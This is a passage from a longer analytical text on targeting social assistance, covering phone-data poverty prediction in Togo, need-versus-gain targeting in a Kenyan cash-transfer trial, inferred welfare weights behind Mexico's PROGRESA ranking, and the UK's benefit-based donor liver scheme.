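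## Cash transfers in Togo and Kenya: the poorest households or the largest gains

Austria's economists had to estimate gains from the records of people caseworkers had already picked for help. Cash transfer programmes offer better evidence, because researchers have tested many of them in randomised trials. With enough trial data, they can predict how much a particular household will gain. Most programmes still rank households by need alone, and much of the research on them asks how to measure need more accurately or more cheaply.

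### Predicting poverty from phone records

In April 2020, Togo launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme that paid people through their mobile phones. The government had no register of household incomes to choose recipients from. When it extended Novissi to rural areas later that year, it worked with the charity GiveDirectly to select the 100 poorest cantons (small districts), and then used machine learning to find the poorest phone subscribers there. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe the model in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*.

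The model's target variable was an estimate of consumption. A national survey in 2018–19 had measured the consumption of 6,171 households. The researchers used it to fit a proxy means test, a formula that estimates consumption from facts that are easier to collect, such as a household's size and possessions. In September 2020 they telephoned subscribers, asked for these facts and gave each person a score. They then trained the model to predict these scores from phone records. A poor person could therefore miss out because the formula overestimated their household's consumption, or because they used their phone in the way richer people do. The model could not score people without a phone.

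The phone model made 4–21% fewer exclusion errors than the geographic rules the government had considered, such as paying everyone in the poorest areas. If a geographic rule missed 500 of every 1,000 poor people, the model would miss between 395 and 480. The model made 9–35% more exclusion errors than methods that need a full social registry, which Togo did not have. It was a reasonable choice in an emergency, but using a registry built beforehand would have reached more poor people.

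In Afghanistan, Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues (2023) later found that phone records identified ultra-poor households nearly as accurately as survey measures of consumption or wealth, and that combining the two worked better than either alone. In a randomised trial of Novissi, surveys showed that the payments had improved recipients' food security and mental health, but estimates based on phone records did not detect these gains. The researchers suggest that phone records are poor at detecting short-term changes among rural people who are all fairly poor. An agency might therefore be able to use phone records to estimate who needs help, but not to measure whether its help worked.

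### Why errors should not all count the same

Like the poverty-line objective, an exclusion error rate takes no account of how poor the excluded households are. Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann (2024), in *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries*, argue that this makes little sense in a society that wants to redistribute. They weight each error by the household's place in the income distribution. If z is the poverty line and y is a household's consumption per person, the welfare weight on a small transfer to that household is

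β = (z / y)^ρ,

where ρ is the inequality aversion of the CRRA function. A household on the line has a weight of 1, poorer households have higher weights and richer ones have lower weights.

Suppose that ρ is 1 and a model wrongly selects a household at 110% of the poverty line instead of one at 95%. Their weights are 0.91 and 1.05, so the mistake loses 0.14 units of welfare. If another model selects a household at twice the poverty line instead of one at half of it, the weights are 0.5 and 2, and the loss is 1.5 units. Ten of the smaller mistakes do less harm than one of the larger, even though they count as ten times as many errors. Setting ρ to zero makes all the weights equal, so an agency that only counts its errors has in effect chosen zero inequality aversion.

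Better weights do not correct errors in the data, however. Dietrich and colleagues built proxy means tests for Malawi and Tanzania and examined errors in reported consumption and changes over time in how well household characteristics predict it. These problems made the models more likely to classify small poor households as not poor, and accounted for up to half of the welfare lost through targeting errors. An ordinary evaluation would have missed that loss because it would have used the same faulty data to identify the poor. Outsiders would also have had trouble finding the problem. Of ten public cash programmes in East Africa that used proxy means tests, only five shared information about their method and only one had published its full formula.

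### Choosing how much to pay

A proxy means test normally gives the same amount to every household it selects. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) treats the amount as part of the problem. A policy t(x) pays an amount that depends on a household's observable features x, and the best policy solves

minimise E[L(Y + t(X))] subject to E[t(X)] ≤ B.

Y is consumption per person before the transfer, B is the budget per person, and the loss function L gives the social cost of leaving someone at a given level of consumption.

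Minimising the poverty rate, the most obvious loss function, can favour the least poor over the poorest. Suppose the poverty line is $2.15 a day, three people live on $2.05, $1.65 and $1.15, and the planner has 60 cents to distribute. Lifting the first two to the line costs 60 cents and cuts the number of poor people from three to one, but the poorest person gets nothing. The paper proves that this kind of unfairness can also arise when the planner has imperfect information about consumption.

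The poverty gap adds up how far people fall below the poverty line. A dollar reduces the gap only if the recipient would still be below the line without it, so the best policy sends each dollar to the households most likely to still be below the line. Under this policy, households that look poorer never get less than households that look richer. The paper estimates the policy's cost from surveys in 34 countries with 76% of the world's extreme poor. Reducing the poverty rate to 1% in each country would cost $211 billion a year in total. That is 19% of the cost of paying everyone $2.15 a day, but four times what it would cost a planner who knew each household's consumption exactly.

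The researchers then replaced the poverty gap with a welfare objective, the average logarithm of consumption, which also counts gains to people above the poverty line. In Togo, this led to more large transfers, including some above $2.15 a day, which would never be optimal under the poverty objective. Across the 34 countries, though, the poverty policy achieved welfare only 1% lower for the same budget. (A percentage of a logarithm is hard to interpret because it depends on the units. If consumption is in dollars a day and the typical person has $4, the loss is like everyone consuming about 1.4% less.) The results are so close because the households that look most likely to be poor are also those for whom the model predicts an extra dollar would raise welfare most. Better data could widen the difference by identifying people just above the line, whose gains don't affect the poverty gap.

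The data used to set payments can matter more than the choice between these two objectives. Using only satellite images in Togo would raise the cost of reaching the 1% target by 18% compared with using household surveys. Giving every household a questionnaire would cost an extra $16 million but save $272 million in transfers.

All these calculations assume that a household's consumption rises by exactly the amount it receives. This may understate the total benefit, because people who invest the money may gain more than the transfer. But it also means that a dollar raises every household's consumption by the same amount, so a planner has no reason to look for households that would gain more.

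### The Kenyan trial

*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) dropped this assumption in a study of a rural Kenyan programme run by GiveDirectly, a charity that Paul Niehaus co-founded. Their 2022 working paper with the same title describes the trial. Households with thatched roofs were eligible, and they made up between 35% and 40% of households in the study's 653 villages. In villages that the researchers had randomly assigned to treatment, GiveDirectly offered every eligible household about $1,000 in three instalments. This was worth $1,871 after adjusting for local prices, or 75% of a typical household's annual spending. (All the Kenyan amounts below use the adjusted dollars.) Eligible households in the other villages got nothing.

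The planner wants to choose recipients so as to maximise

Σ W(Y⁰ + TΔ),

where Y⁰ is what a household would have without the transfer, Δ is its gain, and T is 1 if it gets the transfer and 0 if it does not. W turns the result into social value. Unless W is a straight line or everyone would gain the same amount, the planner has to consider both need and gain. The researchers apply W to consumption per person and multiply the result by household size, so that every person counts equally.

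The researchers predicted Y⁰ and Δ from 16 facts collected before the transfers, such as household size, livestock and the number of meals eaten the day before. They predicted need with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits households into groups with different outcomes. They predicted gain with a causal forest, whose trees split households into groups that differ most in the gap between treated and untreated households. For example, household size would make a good split if transfers raised consumption by $500 among large households and $200 among small ones. The causal forest uses some households to choose the splits and others to estimate the gains, which makes its estimates less likely to reflect chance patterns.

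The researchers divided their 4,749 households into five parts and made predictions for each part with models trained on the other four. They repeated this with 150 different divisions. The surveys took place at random times between 9 and 31 months after transfers were due to start in a village, so the models could also average each household's need and gain over 21 months. They then checked the actual gains by comparing treated and untreated households within each predicted group.

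### Who was needy and who gained

The neediest half of households were those with the lowest predicted consumption per person without a transfer, and the highest-gain half were those with the largest predicted gain per household. Only 26% of the neediest half were also in the highest-gain half, compared with an expected 50% if need and gain were unrelated. The table gives the published figures for both halves and for the half that a planner with moderate inequality aversion would choose.

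| | Neediest half | Highest-gain half | Moderate planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in household | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Children | 1.3 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Age of household head | 45 | 40 | 48 |
| Headed by a woman | 43% | 20% | 38% |
| Respondent is a widow | 36% | 12% | 32% |
| Owns livestock | 18% | 37% | 33% |
| Gain in yearly household consumption | $247 | $405 | $439 |

The highest-gain half gained 64% more than the neediest half. According to the 2022 working paper, without the transfer the neediest half would have consumed 45% less per person than the highest-gain half. Average consumption was $729 per person a year, so the paper's percentages imply about $500 for the neediest half and $910 for the highest-gain half. Household size was by far the best predictor of both need and gain. The working paper suggests that larger households may be better able to spare someone for a risky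 venture that pays well.

The households chosen by the planner, shown in the last column, illustrate why it helps to predict both need and gain. They gained at least as much as the highest-gain half and were not much better off than the neediest half. When the analysis predicted need from untreated households alone, it estimated that they would have consumed $554 per person, compared with $505 for the neediest half and $910 for the highest-gain half. Many were headed by older people or widows, so choosing recipients partly by gain does not have to mean choosing young entrepreneurs.

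The evidence about gains is weaker than the evidence about need. The highest-gain half gained $34 more in assets than the neediest half, but the 95% confidence interval included zero, ranging from $58 less to $123 more. When an algorithm chose which household facts to use, the gap in consumption gains shrank to $89, and its interval also included zero. The neediest half remained much poorer in every version of the analysis.

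The result also depends on the model. The half of households that ordinary regression ranked highest for gains was predicted to gain $821 but gained $351, hardly more than the $335 for the neediest half. With LASSO, a regression method that drops weak predictors, the neediest half gained slightly more than the half predicted to gain most. Haushofer and colleagues take this as a reason to use methods designed to predict gains, and the regression's large overestimate supports them. But a government without a large trial and some expertise could easily end up with a model that passes over needier households for others that gain no more.

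### How much inequality aversion is extreme?

The article's abstract concludes that choosing recipients solely by need is unattractive "unless the planner's preferences are extremely redistributive". To judge this claim, one has to know what the numbers in W mean. The main version uses constant absolute risk aversion (CARA),

W(y) = (1 − e^(−αy)) / α,

where α now stands for inequality aversion, not capacity. At α = 0 the function becomes a straight line and only gain counts.

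Haushofer and colleagues explain α through a 50-50 gamble on $0 or $100. The certainty equivalent is the sure payment that a person would value as much as the gamble. It is $50 for someone who does not mind risk and less for someone more cautious. The same reasoning applies to inequality, because choosing between societies without knowing one's place in them is also a gamble. Someone who dislikes risk would prefer the more equal society, even if its average income were somewhat lower.

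The gamble makes high values of α look milder than they are, because $100 is small compared with the differences between these households. Under CARA, an extra dollar for someone living on $500 a year counts e^(400α) times as much as one for someone living on $900, and those amounts are close to the averages for the two halves. The third column of the table gives this multiple, and the other columns give the published results for consumption.

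| α | Sure payment worth as much as the gamble | Value of a dollar at $500 relative to one at $900 | Neediest half chosen | Highest-gain half chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.0005 | $49 | 1.2 | 43% | 79% |
| 0.0010 | $49 | 1.5 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | $41 | 20 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.0150 | $33 | 403 | 96% | 29% |

At this α, a dollar for the poorer person is worth 20 dollars for the richer one, although both are poor by most standards. The same α implies accepting $41 in place of an even chance of $100, which does not sound extreme. At α = 0.0150, a person would rather live on $550 a year for certain than take an even chance of $500 or $900. Few people would, so "extremely redistributive" is a fair description of a planner with this α, who would choose almost nobody outside the neediest half.

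An agency that must choose one half or the other needs much less aversion to prefer the neediest half. The highest-gain half gained 1.64 times as much, so the neediest half is preferable once a dollar there counts for more than about 1.64 times as much as a dollar in the highest-gain half. That requires an α of just over 0.0012, with a certainty equivalent of about $48. The logarithm gives a dollar in the neediest half about 1.8 times the weight, so it would also favour that half, though only slightly. This calculation uses averages and ignores differences within each half, but it suggests that the Kenyan results are a good argument for considering gain alongside need, not in place of it.

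The published figures are also less favourable to targeting by gain than the 2022 working paper was. The working paper stated that the planner would choose at least as many households from the highest-gain half as from the neediest half for any α up to 0.015. In the published results, this is true at α = 0.0010 but clearly false at α = 0.0075.

With the CRRA function, the planner chooses 53% of the neediest half and 68% of the highest-gain half at ρ = 2, and 64% and 59%, respectively, at ρ = 4. The planner therefore switches from favoring the highest-gain half to favoring the neediest half within the standard range for ρ. CRRA cannot handle negative consumption, so the researchers shifted all the predictions by a constant to make the lowest one $200. As in the example of the five applicants, an upward shift gives the poor less priority at any given ρ.

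### Household size and the choice of outcome

Every household got the same amount, or about $630 per person in an average household from the neediest half and $310 per person in one from the highest-gain half. Dividing the average household gain by household size gives about $83 per person in the neediest half and $67 in the highest-gain half. So individuals in the neediest half may well have gained more, even though their households gained less. The planner prefers the larger households partly because one transfer reaches twice as many people.

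That is defensible if everyone counts equally and each transfer costs the same. But the agency could pay by household size, and we cannot tell from the trial what smaller transfers to small households would have achieved. If the first few hundred dollars do more good than the last few hundred, paying small households less would let the agency reach more of them and achieve more per dollar. Measuring consumption per person also ignores the savings from sharing a home. Accounting for those savings would make larger households look better off relative to small ones.

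An agency could also reach different decisions from the same trial with the same α, depending on whether it measured consumption, assets or income. For assets, the planner already favours the neediest half slightly at α = 0.0010, choosing 63% of them and 61% of the highest-gain half. (American Economic Review's *Erratum* (2025) corrects a row label that had given this α as 0.010, which would make a planner mildly averse to inequality look strongly averse.) For income, the planner still chooses 63% of the highest-gain half at α = 0.0150.

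Food security seems to have improved about equally in the two halves. The researchers measured it with an index based on questions such as how often people had skipped meals or gone to bed hungry. The index improved by 0.14 in the neediest half and 0.12 in the highest-gain half, a difference well within the margin of error. Total spending on food, however, rose by $73 in the neediest half and $131 in the highest-gain half. Haushofer and colleagues point out that the index behaves like a measure per person, so a fixed sum has less effect on it in a large household. This explains the discrepancy, but it does not make the index the wrong objective. If a programme exists to stop people going hungry, what matters is whether each person eats enough, and on that measure need and gain did not clearly conflict.

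### Effects on neighbours

Transfers also affect people who do not receive them. Earlier research on the same trial estimated that the local economy grew by $2.50 for every dollar paid out. If all neighbours benefit equally, a CARA planner should still choose the same households, because adding the same amount S to everyone's consumption multiplies every household's contribution by the same factor, e^(−αS).

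The ranking could change if some recipients help their neighbours more than others do. The researchers found no strong evidence of this, but their trial was not designed to detect it, because GiveDirectly used the same eligibility rule in every village. They estimate that measuring the effect of adding or removing a group as small as 4% of the population would take an experiment about 100 times larger than one that measures the effect on recipients.

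Households with larger gains probably spend more in local shops and hire more local workers. If these spillovers are proportional to gains, the planner should give more weight to gains than the main results imply. The argument is plausible but untested, and it would fail if the households that gained most spent their extra money on goods from elsewhere.

### Rewarding people who are already ahead

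A household with several healthy adults and some livestock can gain more from $1,871 than an elderly widow living alone. An agency that pays the first household because it will gain more rewards an advantage the household already had, and it passes over the widow for the same reasons that made her poor.

Even with this advantage, the highest-gain half would have consumed only about $910 per person a year, not far above the extreme poverty line of roughly $800. Haushofer and colleagues (2022) also suggest that households might accept an objective that counts gains if they had to choose it before knowing their own circumstances. But this argument works only if the planner uses the α that people would choose in that position, and the table shows how much the results depend on α.

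Repeated programmes make the objection more serious. The researchers simulated a second round of transfers and found that, at α = 0.0010, only 12% of households would change status. About 23% of all households were in the neediest half and missed out in the first round, and 11% of these would get a transfer in the second. At α = 0.0150, very few of the neediest households would miss out in the first round, and 97% of those would get a transfer in the second. A moderate planner who reran the same formula every few years would mostly pass over the same poor people each time.

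One remedy is to add welfare weights for people with a special claim. The planner at α = 0.0004 chose 50% of the neediest half and 69% of the highest-gain half when it used weights that favour widows, estimated from how Indonesian villagers ranked their neighbours. This helps widows but does little for other people with small gains. The working paper proposes combining programmes, so that cash could go to the people who would gain most from it while another programme tackled whatever prevents the neediest from benefiting. That would answer much of the objection if the second programme existed and had the money to reach them. An agency that can offer only cash has to decide how many of the neediest it is willing to leave out.

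### Learning about gains while serving people in need

An agency that always serves the neediest people never finds out how they would have done without help. Choosing recipients at random would show this, but would give many places to people who need them less. Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, propose a compromise in which needier people have a better chance of a place but nobody is certain to be accepted or refused.

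If p(x) is the chance of a place for people with features x and u(x) is the value of serving them according to need, a simplified version of their problem is to

maximise E[p(x)u(x)] subject to E[1/p(x) + 1/(1 − p(x))] ≤ c,

while staying within the number of places. The expression in the constraint measures how imprecise the estimate of the programme's average effect will be, and c is the most imprecision the agency will accept. If nearly everyone in a group gets a place, very few people remain for comparison, so 1/(1 − p) becomes large. Changing c gives the agency a menu of options that runs from a plain lottery to an almost strict ranking by need.

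Suppose an agency can serve half of its applicants. With an equal lottery, every p is 0.5 and the expression equals 4. If people in the neediest half have an 85% chance and everyone else has a 15% chance, the expression equals about 7.8. This second design needs nearly twice as many applicants to estimate the effect equally well, but the agency reaches 85% of the neediest half instead of 50%.

Wilder and Welle tested their method on human services data from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They found that an agency could often achieve 90% of the best possible result for reaching people in need, with less than twice the sample a randomised trial would require. But some of the neediest people lose a place by chance. This is easier to justify for people near the cut-off, where small errors in the score may decide who gets help anyway, than for people in obvious danger. An agency could exempt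 people in obvious danger from the lottery.

Knowing a programme's average effect is enough to decide whether to continue it. To rank people by gain, an agency has to know how the effect differs between them, which takes far more data. The Kenyan study covered 4,749 households and assigned villages at random, but it still could not rule out that the neediest half gained as much in assets as the highest-gain half.

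## Mexico's PROGRESA: working out the values behind an existing ranking

The researchers in Kenya started from a welfare function and used it to choose households. Most agencies already have a ranking in use but no written welfare function. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) ask which objective would have produced such a ranking, given how much each household stood to gain.

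Economists first asked this question about taxes. The standard problem is to design the best income tax for a given welfare function. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) recounts how Vidar Christiansen inverted this problem in 1977 to find the welfare weights that would make an existing tax the best one. Rosenfeld and Xu suggest doing the same for prediction policies. A ranking for social assistance is harder to invert than an income tax because it can depend on many characteristics besides income and can affect health and schooling as well as spending.

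### The programme and its poverty score

Mexico's federal government launched PROGRESA in 1997. It paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month (about $20 at the time) if they kept up regular doctor's visits or school attendance. About 99% of enrolled households met the conditions, and Björkegren and colleagues treat the programme as a plain cash transfer.

Officials selected poor communities and then ranked the households in each by a poverty score. To build the score, they first classified households as poor or not poor by income per person, then used a statistical method to approximate that classification from characteristics such as household structure, indigenous language, occupation and housing materials. The resulting lists were reviewed at community meetings, and a few classifications were changed. The score was therefore a proxy means test and was not designed to find the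 households that would gain most.

PROGRESA started in stages, which created a randomised trial. Of 506 villages, 320 joined in the summer of 1998 and 186 had to wait until 2000. The analysis covers 7,767 households that had at least one child aged 5 or under and another aged 6 to 16.

### One ranking, three explanations

Suppose an agency puts every household in group A ahead of every household in group B. If a transfer is worth 10 units to any household, the agency must be giving group A a higher welfare weight. If it is worth 20 units to A households and 10 to B households, equal weights would explain the order. If it is worth 40 to A households and 10 to B households, the agency could weight each unit of A's gain at only 0.3 times a unit of B's and still put A first.

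A ranking this clear-cut sets only a minimum for the weight on A. If A households gain 20 and B households gain 10, for example, any weight above 0.5 would produce it. An analyst can estimate the weight more precisely if the ranking mixes the two groups. If an A household that would gain 20 ranks level with a B household that would gain 16, the implied weight on A is 0.8.

### Fitting an objective to the ranking

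Björkegren and colleagues first predicted each household's gains, using a regression in which the effect of the transfer varied with the household's characteristics. Causal forests, the method from the Kenyan study, gave similar results. They looked at three outcomes: log consumption per person, sick days among young children, and days of school missed by older ones. On average, the programme raised consumption by about 16% and cut sick days by 0.165 per child, but had almost no effect on missed school. Indigenous households had larger gains in consumption than others.

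The value of serving household i is then

Vᵢ = wᵢ × (b₁cᵢ + b₂sᵢ + b₃mᵢ + a).

Here c, s and m are the predicted changes in log consumption, sick days and missed school days, and the b's set how much each change counts. The constant a is the value of giving a household the transfer regardless of its effect on the three outcomes. The researchers fix a at 1, so the b's are measured relative to it. The welfare weight w depends on income, household size, and the age, education and indigenous status of the household head.

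No formula of this kind will reproduce a real ranking exactly, so the researchers use an ordinal logit, which assumes that a household with a higher V is more likely to rank higher. A household with a V of 2, for example, has a chance of e² / (e² + e¹), or 73%, of ranking above one with a V of 1. The model compares each household with all those below it, and the researchers choose the weights that make the observed order most probable.

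If w could depend on every recorded characteristic, the weights alone could account for the ranking, and the researchers could not tell how much gains counted. They therefore leave out of w some details that help to predict gains, such as the number of men aged 55 or over and of women aged 20 to 34, on the assumption that the policy's preferences did not depend on them. They can then infer how much gains counted by comparing the ranks of households that have the same income, size and other characteristics in w but different predicted gains.

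The assumption is questionable because the poverty score itself used household structure. If a certain mix of ages raised a household's score as a sign of poverty, and such households also gained more, the method would count a concern with poverty as a concern with gains. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge this general problem and advise analysts to let w depend on anything that might signal need. For an analyst who can't justify leaving anything out, they recommend fixing some of the values in advance and estimating the rest.

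### What the ranking implied

The table converts the published estimates into multipliers, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A multiplier of 0.84 means that a benefit to such a household counts 0.84 times as much as the same benefit to an otherwise identical household. The first column of figures shows the multipliers that the 1999 ranking would suggest if everyone gained equally.

| Characteristic | 1999 ranking, ignoring gains | 1999 score, allowing for gains | 2003 score, allowing for gains | Residents' answers in 2023 |
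|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 1.83 | 0.84 (0.80–0.96) | 1.06 (1.01–1.22) | 1.07 (1.06–1.07) |
| Twice the income | 0.85 | 0.88 (0.85–0.91) | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | 0.95 (0.83–1.09) |
| One more member | 1.12 | 1.11 (1.09–1.13) | 1.09 (1.08–1.10) | 1.02 (0.98–1.05) |
| Head 10 years older | 0.82 | 0.85 (0.81–0.90) | 0.99 (0.96–1.02) | 1.04 (1.02–1.05) |
| Head finished middle school | 0.37 | 0.48 (0.39–0.61) | 0.66 (0.56–0.74) | 0.94 (0.91–0.97) |

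Indigenous households ranked much higher than similar households, but their larger gains more than account for the difference. Once the model allows for those gains, the implied weight on indigenous households is about 16% lower than on others. (The article's figure of 17.4% comes from reading the logarithm directly as a percentage.) Suppose an indigenous household would gain 0.30 in log consumption and an otherwise identical household 0.10. With the estimated b₁ of 6.07, and ignoring health and schooling, their values are 0.84 × (6.07 × 0.30 + 1) = 2.4 and 6.07 × 0.10 + 1 = 1.6. The indigenous household ranks first despite its lower weight, and would do so with any gain above about 0.15.

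VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, concludes that critics who accused PROGRESA of ethnic favouritism would have an incomplete view of the programme. That conclusion is better supported than the negative weight. The implied weight on indigenous households became positive when the researchers measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, though it was still smaller relative to the other weights than the ranking alone would suggest. It was also positive when they used only the list of eligible households and ignored the order. Switching between pesos and logs changes which households appear to gain most, so the welfare weights must change to fit the same ranking.

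The first version of the research, *(Machine) Learning what Policymakers Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2021), reached the opposite conclusion, that the ranking implied a higher weight on indigenous households, enough to move them up by 13.3 percentiles. It added the effects of different characteristics on the weight instead of multiplying them, and predicted gains with causal forests. It also found that wealthier households benefited most, whereas in the published version poorer households had the larger gains in consumption. The data can support the claim that the ranking exaggerates how much the programme favoured indigenous households, but not a firm claim that the programme gave them less weight.

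The weights on outcomes have to be interpreted differently, because households choose how to use the money. A household that divides its budget as it thinks best values the last peso it spends on food about as much as the last peso it saves. An objective based on households' own judgment would count the transfer itself, through a, and put no extra weight on how they used it. But the estimated weight on log consumption is 6.07 (interval from 4.04 to 7.19), well above zero. Economists would call this paternalism, because the ranking implies that consumption matters more than households think it does.

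The summary on VoxDev suggests that the programme's designers may have worried that parents were spending too little on their children. However, the score also included signs of poverty that are missing from w, such as poor housing. If households with those signs had larger proportional gains, b₁ would be positive even without any intention to overrule parents.

### The comparison with residents

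In 2023 the researchers asked 429 Mexican residents which households should get transfers and which results mattered most. VoxDev reports that the residents' values were broadly similar to those implied by PROGRESA, except that residents favoured indigenous households. The residents' weights for income, household size and education had the same direction as those implied by the 1999 score, but their sizes can differ greatly. The score implied that benefits to a household count about half as much if its head finished middle school, while the median resident would have counted them only 6% less. Residents also gave children's health more weight than the score did, and more than they expected parents to give it.

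The government revised the poverty score in 2003 to give older and smaller households more priority. The implied weights on income and indigenous status moved almost exactly to the residents' medians, although the survey took place twenty years later. The new score still treated education much more harshly than the residents did.

### What other objectives would have done

The researchers could also use the predicted gains to work out which households other objectives would have put first. The objectives based on a single outcome keep the household weights from the 1999 score. Outcomes are monthly averages for all households, and the two middle columns compare households that are alike in other respects.

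| Objective | Priority of indigenous households | Priority of richer households | Consumption, compared with 1999 score | Missed school days per child | Sick days per child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 score | Higher | Lower | – | 0.169 | 0.645 |
| Residents' values | Higher | Lower | +1.4% | 0.162 | 0.634 |
| Equal household weights | Higher | Lower | +1.6% | 0.169 | 0.649 |
| Consumption only | Higher | Lower | +1.6% | 0.172 | 0.651 |
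| Schooling only | Slightly lower | Higher | −0.5% | 0.146 | 0.641 |
| Health only | About equal | Higher | −0.9% | 0.172 | 0.600 |

An education ministry that cared only about attendance would have put richer households first, even with weights that favoured poor households, and would have cut missed school days by 14%. A health ministry that cared only about sick days would also have favoured richer households and would have given indigenous households no priority. Ranking households by the residents' values would have done slightly better than the 1999 score on all three outcomes.

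The averages differ surprisingly little given how different the rankings are. One reason is that every simulated policy serves as many households as the real one did, and only about 14% of the households in the sample were ineligible. A new ranking can change who gets the transfer only by swapping some of those households for an equal number of others. The choice of objective could matter much more in a programme that served only 10% of households.

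### Implied, intended and justified values

The implied values are those that would explain the ranking, given the gains researchers later estimated. They need not be what anyone intended. PROGRESA's policy documents emphasised the health and education of poor children, yet these two outcomes account for less than 1% of the programme's implied value. About 45% comes from consumption and 55% from simply providing the transfer. The officials who built the score were trying to identify low-income households and could not have known the results of the later trial.

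A mistaken belief about who benefits can look like a preference for one group. Austria's AMS planned to put its middle group ahead of its low group, although some programs, such as temporary jobs, raised employment more in the low group (5.6 points) than in the middle group (4.4 points). Taken at face value, the plan implies that AMS valued a job for someone in the middle group at least 1.27 times as highly as one for someone in the low group. But AMS had defended the plan as efficient, so the 1.27 probably reflects a mistake about who would benefit more.

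The analyst's choices can also mislead. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of a racially biased policy, which may appear to favour a certain income level if the analyst leaves race out of the model and income is correlated with race. Outcomes that the analyst leaves out are given no value. Some PROGRESA households invested part of their transfers, which may have raised their later incomes, but the main analysis does not count this benefit. If an official had deliberately favoured families likely to invest, the analysis would attribute that preference to some other reason.

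The method also needs accurate estimates of what each household stood to gain, including households the agency turned away. The 2021 version lists this as a requirement, because researchers can't work out why one household ranked below another without knowing what each stood to gain. PROGRESA's trial covered only eligible households, so the researchers had to extrapolate to the others. Their results were similar when they dropped the ineligible households. That is reassuring for this sample, but it doesn't show whether the extrapolation was correct.

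Even a value that someone intended may be unjustified. If officials dislike a minority and rank its members last, the method will give that minority a low weight. The same problem arises in research on taxes. Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, inferred welfare weights from American taxes between 1979 and 2010. They argue that the results either undermine the moral relevance of such inferences or challenge assumptions that economists routinely make about welfare. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* describes research by Backus and colleagues on consumer surplus, the difference between what people would pay for something and what it costs them. They found that a planner who maximised it would implicitly give more weight to people with high incomes, which few governments would do openly.

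Hendren (2014), in *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights*, avoids the moral question by treating the weights as prices. He estimates that giving low earners an extra dollar through tax credits costs the US government about $1.15, because some people adjust their earnings to get a larger credit. A dollar of tax cuts for high earners costs only about $0.65, because they respond by earning more and so pay more tax. The existing tax schedule would therefore be best for a planner who valued a dollar for the poor 1.77 times as much as a dollar for the rich. But by changing taxes, the government can also turn a dollar for the poor into $1.77 for the rich. In a 2019 draft, *Efficient Welfare Weights*, Hendren points out that even someone who disagrees with the tax schedule can use the weights as prices.

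### From audit to objective

An audit needs only the implied values. To check whether a programme does what its sponsors promised, an auditor can compare the recovered weights with the sponsors' stated aims or with a survey, and look more closely at any surprising weight. VoxDev suggests that a local charity could audit a proposed vaccine allocation and present the results at a public hearing, without needing officials' permission. The charity would still need the ranking and good estimates of who benefits, which few agencies publish. DWP, for instance, has withheld far simpler figures about its advances model.

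Using the weights to write a new objective requires much more. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) distinguish between understanding a decision maker and imitating one. They show how an algorithm could learn a planner's inequality aversion from past choices. For example, a planner who would rather give two people 1 unit each than give one of them 3 and the other 0 is willing to give up some total welfare for equality. The number of choices the algorithm needs grows only slowly with the population if it is given each person's weight, but slightly faster than the population if it must learn the weights too. Their case for imitation assumes that the decision maker is competent and was trying to serve the public, and the method tests neither assumption.

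PROGRESA's weights show why such a test is needed. The low weight on households with an educated head is one of the clearest results in the study, and it presumably arose because officials used schooling as a sign that a household was not poor. That is a defensible way to guess income in a proxy means test. But if a new objective used the same number as a welfare weight, a child's illness would count half as much when the head of the household had finished middle school. A new programme with better income data would have no reason to keep the low weight.

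The implied weight on indigenous households should not go into a new objective either, since its sign depends on whether the analyst measures consumption in pesos or in logs. The weights on income and household size are better candidates, because they keep the same sign in nearly every version of the analysis and a minister could explain to the public why poorer and larger families should come first. But the case for using them would rest on that explanation and on the public's acceptance of it, and officials could have made the same case without the 1999 ranking. An agency can also ask people for their values directly, as a food charity in Pittsburgh did.

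## Donor livers in the United Kingdom: life-years as the measure of benefit

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that matches donated organs to patients in the United Kingdom, chose its objective for livers in advance and published it, whereas economists had to infer the objective behind Mexico's household ranking two decades after officials drew it up. Since 20 March 2018 it has ranked most adults on the waiting list by a statistical model's estimate of how much longer they would live if they received the liver on offer. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, who helped design this National Liver Offering Scheme, believe it is the first to offer organs by predicted benefit (*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). Like the Kenyan planner, the scheme ranks people by gain, but it does so every day, and patients with a low rank may die waiting for a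 liver.

### Need, utility or benefit

Before 2018, donor livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and doctors at each centre usually chose the patient who seemed to need a transplant most. In November 2013, a working group began looking for a national rule that would minimise deaths on the waiting list and maximise survival from the day a patient joined the list.

The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes the three goals the NHS considered. Ranking by need puts the sickest patients first. Ranking by utility favours those who would live longest after a transplant, and ranking by benefit favours those whose lives the transplant would extend most. Each rule would choose a different one of these three hypothetical patients.

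| Patient | Survival without a transplant | Survival with a transplant | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 days | 1,300 days | 1,100 days |
| B | 1,000 days | 1,700 days | 700 days |
| C | 400 days | 1,600 days | 1,200 days |

Patient A ranks first by need, patient B by utility and patient C by benefit. The working group recommended benefit in November 2014 as a way to combine need and utility. Most countries rank by need, partly because survival after a transplant is hard to predict, as *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* explains.

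### How the score works

The Transplant Benefit Score combines two survival models, which statisticians fitted to the records of the UK Transplant Registry. One model, M1, predicts how long a patient will survive on the waiting list. The other, M2, predicts how long the same patient will survive after receiving the liver on offer. If S₁(t) and S₂(t) are the two models' probabilities that the patient will still be alive after t days, the score is

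TBS = ∫ [S₂(t) − S₁(t)] dt, from t = 0 to t = 1,826.

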